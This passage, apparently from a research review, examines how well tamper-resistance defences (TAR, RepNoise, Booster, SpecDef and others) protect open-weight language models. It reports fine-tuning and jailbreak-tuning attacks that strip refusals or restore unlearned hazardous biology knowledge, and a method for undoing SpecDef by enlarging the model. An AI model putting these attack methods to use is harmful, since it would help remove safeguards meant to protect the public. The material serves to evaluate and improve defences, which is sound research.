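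The estimate also becomes outdated quickly. Many of the failures in computer security came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, and anyone who kept the weights can apply better methods as they appear. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added little.

Few other developers publish such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering evaluations. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Meta generally gives no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities when it evaluates its Llama models.

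### A checklist for reading a claim

- Who is the attacker, and what data and tools do they have? What would the longest attack cost in money or GPU-hours?
- How many settings and random seeds did the researchers try, and did they report the worst result as well as the average?
- Did anyone design an attack around the way this particular defence works?
- Was the model still useful before and after the attack, on several kinds of task?
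- Do the results hold with another prompt format, and when the model answers in its own words?
- Do the test questions also appear in the data for the defence or the attack?
- If the claim is that knowledge is gone, did the researchers retrain on independent facts and run the same test on a model that never had the knowledge?
- Do the models in a comparison share the same base model, and did they start the attack from similar scores?

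## How have the methods fared in independent tests?

Most published results for these methods come from the people who developed them. Qi and colleagues showed with RepNoise and TAR how much results can change when someone else runs the attack. Later studies tested many more defences against the same attacks, which makes the scores easier to compare. The largest is TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues tried to remove the refusals of 21 open-weight models.

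### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Sixteen of the models were ordinary releases from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had trained to be more robust, one of them with TAR. None had more than about eight billion parameters.

Hossain and colleagues tampered with each model in nine ways. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless text, with LoRA or by changing every weight, to imitate an honest customer. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data. Of these six, one used a French translation and three used jailbreak-tuning, which teaches a model to give in to a particular style of prompt. The ninth altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

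For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the researchers used an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the prompt format. They discarded any attacked model that had lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. A model that started at 45% could fall to 40.5%. From the rest, they kept the model with the highest score on StrongREJECT, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is.

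Every model scored above 0.74 after its worst attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed every weight and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker loses little by using the simplest method. In smaller trials with LoRA and 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, which suggests that larger models are no harder to tamper with.

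A high score does not always mean that the attack removed a safeguard, since Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it. A model can also score lower because its answers are weaker rather than because it is safer. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base refused about equally often (12% and 10%), but the smaller model averaged 0.76 and the larger one 0.84, mainly because the smaller model's answers were less specific and convincing.

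Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. However, the limit is based on 560 questions, all from that test. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for conversation, mathematics, programming and following instructions usually did too. This doesn't show how often those scores fell while MMLU-Pro held steady, so some of the attacked models may be less useful than they appear.

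TamperBench is also the study behind news reports in August 2026 that researchers had defeated the safeguards of 21 open models. The University of Waterloo's announcement, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for harm’* (2026), describes the models as 21 of the most popular open-weight language models. The paper's list is narrower than this description suggests, since all the models are small and five are experimental versions of the same Llama model.

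### What the defences changed

Of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only TAR and CRL did noticeably better than the original on any of the summary scores. CRL trains a model to group its activations on harmful prompts together, so that it cannot give detailed answers to them. Its developers designed it to resist hostile prompts and changes to activations, not fine-tuning. (Two of them, Samuel Simko and Zhijing Jin, also worked on TamperBench, so the test of CRL is not fully independent.)

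The table compares the two with the undefended model. The second grader is a small model trained to imitate the main grader's scores.

| Measure | No defence | CRL | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro before any attack | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Harmfulness after the worst attack | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Average harmfulness after malicious attacks, second grader | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 and did much better on average than in the worst case. The attacked TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. An attacker would probably have to try more methods before finding one that worked well, but at least one did, with a score of 0.76.

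TAR greatly reduced the model's ability. Part of the measured loss came from formatting, because the TAR model did not give a letter in 22% of its answers to the multiple-choice questions. When another language model judged the full answers, TAR's score rose from 18% to 24%, still far below the other defended models, which all scored at least 40%. A low starting score also makes the limit on lost ability hard to apply, because a tenth of 18% is only about ten of the 560 questions.

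Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three eight-billion-parameter models. Booster, SDD, CRL and RSN-Tune, which retrains selected "safety neurons", left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made no difference on the other two models. Targeted Vaccine and CTRL, which rewrites the training data, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about the level of guessing, but the average score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

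Some of these failures may come from the reimplementations rather than the methods. The published learning rate for SDD had little effect, so the researchers used one 40 times higher. They could not show that RSN-Tune worked, even with its developers' own code. Plain fine-tuning on CTRL's data caused the same loss of ability, so the settings or the data may be the cause. Booster passed their initial check, reducing harmfulness after a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03. A faulty reimplementation is therefore a less likely explanation for its failure on the newer models.

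### Accidents and determined attacks

Several of these methods were not designed to withstand a strong attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested Booster and a version of TAR against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. At 16 examples per step, the model would see about 20 harmful examples in 64 steps. This resembles fine-tuning by a customer who has overlooked some harmful examples in a dataset.

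The researchers searched for the most damaging form of this attack on each undefended model, looked for the defence settings that resisted it best, and then attacked the defended models with a new search. Tuning helped. On Qwen3-8B, a tuned Booster gave nearly complete protection against the weak attack, cutting harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, the reduction was only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64 lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

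Tuning also usually reduced the loss of capability caused by the defences. Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.14 at its default settings and by 0.08 after tuning, which is still a large loss for a model that starts at about 0.45.

Tuning made little difference against full-strength LoRA training on harmful data, where harmfulness was 0.82 or more with every defence, model and choice of settings. Booster can therefore be useful to a provider worried about careless customers, at least on some models, but it offers almost no protection against someone who can choose the data and keep training.

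The results may overstate or understate how well the defences would prevent accidental damage. The developers of the tuned defences knew what kind of attack was coming, whereas a provider has to choose settings before seeing a customer's data. But the attacks were also harsher than most accidents, because the search kept the most harmful result, and an honest customer has no reason to look for the most damaging settings. This also applies to the tests with harmless text, after which the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 and CRL 0.26.

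### Longer training and faster learning

Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and unlearning with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then trained each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates, and measured it at 21 points along the way.

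Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs. Even a tiny increase would have counted as breaking a defence, but the average increase was 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, all six defended models scored within 0.013 of the undefended one by the end. A developer who had stopped the test earlier could have reported that some of these defences worked.

One exception was VAA, which kept harmfulness low at every measurement on Zephyr-7B, but not on all the other models. Zloczower and colleagues kept the data and training objective fixed, so nobody knows whether an attack designed for VAA would succeed on Zephyr-7B. In some other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which is a partial success for the defence.

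The learning rate can matter as much as the length of training. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the released RepNoise and TAR models on harmful questions and answers, and counted the steps before a classifier judged more than 60% of their answers harmful. At the lowest learning rate, only about 10% of the RepNoise model's answers were harmful at the end of the run, whereas an undefended Llama-3.1-8B passed 60% after 293 steps. At a rate five times higher, the RepNoise model took 216 steps and the undefended one took 96. At 30 times the lowest rate, they took 63 and 40 steps. RepNoise slowed the attack at every rate, but an attacker who tried a few rates could find one where the delay was short.

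TAR gave less protection in this test. At the middle rates it lasted 103 and 76 steps, compared with 96 and 76 for the undefended Llama. These comparisons are rough because the defended models may not have been built from exactly the same base model as the undefended one.

### Bringing back unlearned knowledge

TamperBench tested only refusals. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of unlearning methods, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tested eight methods of removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by attacking the resulting models in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model's weights or activations. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

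The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. The last column is a conversation score out of 10, which also reflects fluency. Representation rerouting disrupts the activations that lead to harmful answers, and ELM is another unlearning method.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
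| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting had the best overall balance between forgetting and general ability, but prompt tests alone would have made it look far more robust than it was. The strongest prompt attack restored only two percentage points of accuracy, while tampering restored 40. Even a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

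TAR was again the exception, and again its model was badly damaged. The model often struggled to write fluent text, so Che and colleagues consider TAR's resistance unremarkable. That seems right for a developer deciding what to release. But broken text alone doesn't explain why 16 steps were not enough to undo TAR, because gradient difference damaged fluency about as badly and gave no such protection.

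Developers can also use fine-tuning on models whose weights stay private, to get a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might extract. Che and colleagues tested 65 unlearned models, including versions saved during training. Fine-tuning restored at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks in 64 of them, and at least as much as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute in 60. All of these models came from one Llama release, however, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

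Rosati and colleagues tracked the attack for longer. They trained unlearned models on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions, six at a time, and tested them on 255 others. Each run stopped once accuracy passed 60% or after 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs at each of four learning rates. Where no run passed 60%, it gives the final accuracy instead. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

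| Method | Accuracy at start | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| Representation rerouting | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | stopped at 55.8% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | stopped at 46.8% | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | stopped at 49.9% | 63 | 40 | 30 |
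| NPO | 28.2% | stopped at 50.6% | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | stopped at 45.6% | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | stopped at 44.4% | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | stopped at 30.7% | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the three higher rates, most methods passed 60% within 20 to 75 steps. The test ended at 60%, so the models could have recovered more. TAR took about three to seven times as many steps to reach that point as the model that had never unlearned anything. But 66 steps of six questions is only about 400 questions. TAR would have seemed unbreakable if the test had used only the lowest rate.

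Gradient difference did about as well as TAR, though its results varied a lot. The average of 223 steps includes at least one run that never reached 60%. Adding SAM to NPO made little difference, and most of that difference was within the variation between runs. Fan and colleagues had found that SAM slowed relearning considerably in their own, lighter attacks.

Some of the rise in accuracy may be new learning, because Rosati and colleagues did not check that the training questions were unrelated to the test questions. The model without unlearning also improved, from 48.2% to over 60%. A model trained on filtered data still scored only 47.6% after 510 steps at the second-highest rate, which suggests that the other models recovered knowledge they had kept. But that model comes from a different family, and its unfiltered version learns only at the two higher rates, so filtering may not explain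 the whole difference.

The two studies are also not fully independent, because many of the models Che and colleagues released were reused by Rosati and colleagues. (Rosati and colleagues' main table names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, while their appendix names Llama-3-8B-Instruct.) They tested much the same defences with a different attack and got the same broad result. TAR's protection lasted through 16 steps and was gone by about 130, except at the lowest rate.

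### Claimed and confirmed resistance

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, compares what developers report with what other researchers have confirmed. Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In tests by other researchers, the best methods have withstood only several hundred training steps, and ordinary unlearning and safety training have withstood dozens of steps. The methods that last longer tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

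Dan Hendrycks and Peter Henderson, who helped develop TAR and MLAC, co-wrote the review, so this judgement does not come only from critics of the field. The comparison mixes steps with examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, which removes some of the gap. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with steps on both sides, which makes the gap look larger than the review's wording supports. Even so, in the tables above, most unlearning methods fail within a few hundred examples, far short of the thousands claimed.

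According to the review, the problem arises partly because developers usually train a defence against only one class of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also found that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning remain easy to bypass with attacks that involve no training.

Even resistance to thousands of training steps might not deter attackers, because those steps are cheap to run. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but according to the review, it is unclear how much of a barrier that is.

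## What limits does theory set?

Tests can show that a particular defence fails, but an untried one might still succeed. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove what any defence could achieve. Providers want to know whether harmless fine-tuning has to damage safety, and developers who publish weights want to know whether they can slow harmful training enough to matter. The proofs cover idealised versions of both problems, and some papers draw wider conclusions than their proofs support.

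### Safety loss near the aligned weights

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe a safeguard by a set of prompts and the ideal answers to them. A model's utility is the average log-probability it gives to those answers, and the safety loss is the fall in utility after fine-tuning. They assume that the aligned model already gives every answer its ideal probability. The safety loss is then

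average over the alignment prompts of KL(aligned ‖ fine-tuned).

Insurance questions don't enter this average at all, so a KL penalty on customer data measures something else.

This divergence is zero at the aligned weights and never negative, so its slope there is zero. For a small change Δ in the weights,

safety loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher matrix computed on the alignment prompts. EWC uses only the diagonal of such a matrix.

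The assumption that the aligned model is optimal is strong. Some chat models answer many harmful requests even before fine-tuning, and by this definition a version of such a model that refused them all would count as having lost safety. Springer and colleagues show that it is enough to assume the safety loss is at least the quadratic form minus a small error. This weaker assumption still rules out any direction in which a small step would steadily improve safety. The theory therefore describes how good safeguards degrade, but it is little help in understanding a model that was never very safe.

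### How a harmless path can bend

Fine-tuning can't be moving the weights in a random direction, because fine-tuning on harmless data damages refusals and a random step would hardly ever affect safety. In a model with n weights, a random step has about d/n of its squared length in any fixed set of d directions. With seven billion weights and 1,000 directions that affect safety, that is about one part in seven million.

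Springer and colleagues propose that training can start in a harmless direction and then turn. Their "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

- Safety is sensitive to only a few directions, those in which F is large.
- The first gradient of the customer's loss has almost no component in those directions.
- The curvature of the customer's loss bends the training path towards them.

Let g be the gradient of the customer's loss at the aligned weights and H its matrix of second derivatives. If training follows the gradient continuously for a time t, the weights move by

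−t g + (t²/2) H g + smaller terms.

The first term is harmless by assumption. The second can point in a sensitive direction, and it grows with t². The safety loss depends on the square of the movement, so it should grow with t⁴, and training for twice as long would multiply it by 16.

A model with two weights, starting at (0, 0), shows the bend. Suppose the safety loss is 5w₁² and the customer's loss is

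½w₁² + ½w₁w₂ + ½(w₂ − 2)².

At the start, changing w₁ slightly doesn't affect the customer's loss, so training moves only w₂. Once w₂ is positive, a negative w₁ lowers the loss, and w₁ begins to fall, at first by about ½t². Training ends at (−1.33, 2.67), where the safety loss is 8.9.

### What this means for fixed projections and EWC

Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates away from sensitive directions gives only temporary protection, but their theorem covers only training without any protection. In the example, a projection that removes the w₁ part of every step keeps w₁ at zero, however much the customer's loss curves, and EWC pulls w₁ back as it drifts.

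Both can fail if the sensitive directions change as the weights move. Suppose the safety loss is 5(w₁ + w₂²)² instead. At (0, 0) it has the same curvature as before, so a Fisher matrix computed there shows that only w₁ matters. Once w₂ moves away from 0, the loss becomes sensitive to w₂ too.

| Method | Final weights | Safety loss if only w₁ matters | Safety loss if the sensitive direction turns |
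|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | (−1.33, 2.67) | 8.9 | 167 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (−0.09, 2.05) | 0.04 | 84 |
| Fixed projection | (0, 2) | 0 | 80 |

Springer and colleagues recommend methods that track the sensitive directions during training. They also extend their theorem to directions that turn, provided the bending outweighs the turning. But they neither prove that training with a fixed projection must lose safety nor analyse EWC. A provider still has good reason to recompute the Fisher matrix periodically. The stronger evidence against fixed restrictions comes from the experiments in which models lost their refusals even though the weights or layers thought to be important were frozen.

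### Gaps in the quartic law

The proof has a gap even for unprotected training. It subtracts from a t⁴ term an error that can be as large as a multiple of t³. For small t, t³ is much larger than t⁴ (100 times as large at t = 0.01), so the lower bound can be negative, and therefore uninformative, in the early phase of training it is meant to describe.

The bend can also be harmless. If the safety loss is 5(w₁ + w₂²)², fine-tuning on some customers' data would at first lower w₁ by as much as w₂² rises. The path would therefore follow the bottom of a curved valley, and the t⁴ term would disappear even though all three parts of the condition hold. Springer and colleagues claim more than the proof supports when they call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their condition.

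It is also unclear how often real fine-tuning starts in a harmless direction. Qi and colleagues found that refusals collapsed within the first few steps, with large gradients on the opening words, which suggests that training moved the model in sensitive directions from the start. If so, the safety loss would grow with t², a simpler case that Springer and colleagues set aside.

Their experiments test only part of the theory. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets and computed an "overlap score", an estimate of ΔᵀFΔ for the finished update. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated bad financial and medical advice from ordinary data. It did not pick out 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their tendency to damage safety, even though training on them raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70 out of 5, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples.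 With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

The paper doesn't measure the bending or check whether the damage grew with t⁴. Its score also requires the fine-tuned weights, so a provider can't use it as a warning before training. Its estimate of F comes from 100 safe answers, which limits how many sensitive directions the estimate could contain, whatever the model. The paper reports that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before LoRA training and 1.10 after training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics.

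### Does fine-tuning pull a model back towards pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuning an aligned model tends to return it to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

The argument treats a language model as a way to compress text. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so one with probability ½ takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Lowering the training loss therefore amounts to compressing the training data better. Ji and colleagues consider one model that compresses a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a little new data. If the pretraining dataset is k times the size of the alignment dataset, then under their theorem, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining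 data when new data is added. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring much more.

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning happens after pretraining and uses only the new data, so the size of the pretraining dataset doesn't directly affect the gradients. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow the same heavy-tailed pattern in every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this assumption their main theoretical limitation.

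Another problem is that the compression measures for both older datasets rise in the theorem. If the model starts out compressing those datasets together as well as possible, a very small change leaves their total encoded length the same, so if one gets longer, the other must get shorter. With k = 10,000, shortening the pretraining data's encoding by 0.00001 bits per token would lengthen the alignment data's by 0.1 bits per token. The ratio is still large, but the new data determine which dataset's encoding gets longer, and it need not be the alignment data's.

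The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (safe answers or favourable film reviews), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model approaching its pretrained behaviour. Among Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

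In another test, the researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). The losses are not strictly comparable, because the two directions use different answers as training data and some answers are easier to predict.

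A simpler possible explanation for why larger or longer-trained models deteriorate faster is that they learn more from each example, including the harmful ones. To test for a pull towards pretraining, researchers need new data that doesn't itself teach the opposite behaviour.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran such a test and offer a different explanation. They split the effect of a training step into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's own current predictions. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force at a given token is

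−P₊ Σ aᵢ² + P₋ Σ bᵢ².

Here P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe answer, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of each next token in safe and unsafe answers. Suppose a model answers safely 95% of the time and its unsafe answers have ten equally likely first tokens. If its safe answers are refusals that all begin with the same token, the force is −0.945, which pushes strongly against safety. If the refusals also have ten equally likely first tokens, the force is only −0.09. The formula does not include the size of the pretraining dataset.

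To check this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of refusals, ranging from a single fixed template to a wide range of styles, and then trained them on Alpaca. At the same level of safety, the models trained on narrower refusals lost safety faster. Ji and colleagues' theorem does not predict this result because it has no term for variety in the refusals.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether earlier training leaves traces. They trained models to be safe, reversed the training until safety was back near its original level, and then trained them to be safe again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models learned in the last one. If the reversal had fully restored the pretrained state, the length of the first round would have made no difference. The same happened with misaligned behaviour, so a model that looks repaired may still relearn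 that behaviour quickly.

These results limit the elasticity claim without refuting it, and Huang and colleagues present their account as complementary to it. They also found that misaligned models quickly return to normal. But a pull towards pretraining would also produce this recovery, and Ji and colleagues had already seen a similar effect with film reviews. The new theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and assumes that how one example affects predictions on another stays fairly stable. Nobody measured the two forces directly, because that is impractical in a large model.

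*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to individual examples, proposing that those with large gradients are the most likely to trigger a return to pretrained behaviour. Such examples would also be dangerous under Qi and colleagues' account of shallow safety training, which doesn't rely on any pull towards that behaviour.

Ji and colleagues extended their film-review test to a model with 72 billion parameters and saw the same effect. They leave open how much data it takes for elasticity to appear and how strongly it grows with model size. Their results therefore don't support predictions about today's largest models.

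### Resistance as slow training

A stranger with the weights wants to reach a harmful model in as few steps as possible. In their paper on convergence-rate control, Rosati and colleagues treat resistance as an increase in that number. For ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss, a sufficient number of steps is

(L · D / ε)².

D is the distance from the released weights to weights that serve the attacker, and ε is how small the gradient must be before training counts as finished. L limits how fast the gradient can change, and it is at least as large as the greatest curvature of the loss. Making L 100 times as large multiplies the figure by 10,000, but by only 10 for the fastest gradient method on a bowl-shaped loss.

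These figures are numbers of steps guaranteed to be enough, not a minimum that every attacker needs, so raising them doesn't prove that training will be slower.

The developer could try to raise D, but Rosati and colleagues reject weight distance as a defence for pretrained models. The developer could also try to trap the attacker at a point with high loss and no downhill direction. Such points seem to be rare in deep networks and are hard to find, and random noise during training can dislodge a model from them. The remaining option is to use curvature.

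Their method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′ such that

f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) for every input x, while the largest curvature at θ′ is at least c.

The model gives the same answers as before, and the developer chooses c. For example, suppose a model's answer is the product of two weights, a and b. The weights (1, 1) and (1,000, 0.001) both give the answer 1. With the loss ½(1 − ab)², the largest curvature is 2 in the first case and about a million in the second. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, so the limit falls from 1 to about 0.000002.

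SpecDef does this to a few layers of a language model. It takes the directions that a layer's weight matrix amplifies most, multiplies them by a large factor α, and compensates elsewhere so that the model's answers don't change. An attacker must then choose between learning rates that break the model and rates so low that the updates have no effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the procedure took less than 15 seconds on ten layers. Even with α at one billion, scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one point at most.

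Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful questions and answers, three times at each setting. A run ended when more than 60% of answers were harmful or the model broke down. The table shows the average number of steps, followed by the share of harmful answers at the end.

| α | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 293 steps, 62% | 40 steps, 75% |
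| 1,000 | 33 steps, 67% | 10 steps, 25% |
| 10,000 | 13 steps, 62% | 10 steps, 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 steps, 4% | 10 steps, 3% |

Every run broke the model when α was a million, but a smaller α made the attack at the lowest learning rate much faster. Rosati and colleagues explain that raising α also makes the gradients larger, which speeds up training if the steps are still small enough to be stable. A developer who set α too low could therefore help the attacker. The value needed also depends on the task. An α of 10,000 was enough to stop every attempt to restore hazardous biology knowledge to an unlearned model.

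Optimisers that adapt to curvature did not bypass SpecDef at high values of α. However, SpecDef also blocks harmless training, so it would stop a hospital from adapting a downloaded model to its own work.

### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues then prove that an attacker who knows about this kind of defence can undo it. Let M be the largest factor by which any weight matrix in the defended model stretches its input. By making the model about k times as large, the attacker can reduce this factor to

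M^(1/k).

If M is a million, a model three times as large reduces it to 100. If the developer raises M to a trillion, the attacker needs a model six times as large for the same result. The developer therefore has to square M to double the model size the attacker needs.

In a test on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct with every layer defended, the attack needed a model about 4, 6 and 10 times as large for α values of 100,000, one million and ten million. At the highest value, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The resources needed grew faster than the formula alone would suggest, because large factors in many layers compound, but they were still small. On Llama-3.1-8B, Rosati and colleagues tried the attack against only one defended layer, so nobody has measured the resources it needs against a large, fully defended model. They also acknowledge that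 SpecDef doesn't hide its changes and that simpler ways to undo it may exist.

### What the limit covers

The theorem applies to methods that slow a model's training by raising the curvature of the loss without changing the model's answers. A companion theorem shows that such methods can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. It assumes the inputs are bounded and the network's other components can't amplify signals or curvature indefinitely. The main proof is for simple feed-forward networks, and Rosati and colleagues extend it to common architectures, including transformers, under further technical conditions.

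They conclude more broadly that any method designed to maximise an attacker's training time is open to this attack. That conclusion also depends on their argument against weight distance and bad local minima, which rests largely on earlier research and is not part of the theorem. TAR, RepNoise and SEAM all change what the model computes, so the theorem is not evidence against them, though their failures in tests are.

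The theorem also doesn't cover missing knowledge. Undoing SpecDef restores the model's earlier training speed, but if the model never learned some hazardous fact, the attacker still has to supply it. Rosati and colleagues leave out attackers who can train a model from scratch or distil one, and slowing fine-tuning doesn't stop people from getting harmful answers through prompts.

They suggest looking beyond the speed of training for real security against a capable attacker. They name three options but test none of them: hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running; functional encryption, which lets someone compute particular results from encrypted data without seeing the rest; and compiling models. Attestation would protect a model only if people couldn't copy its weights to other machines, and the ability to copy them is much of what makes a model open-weight.
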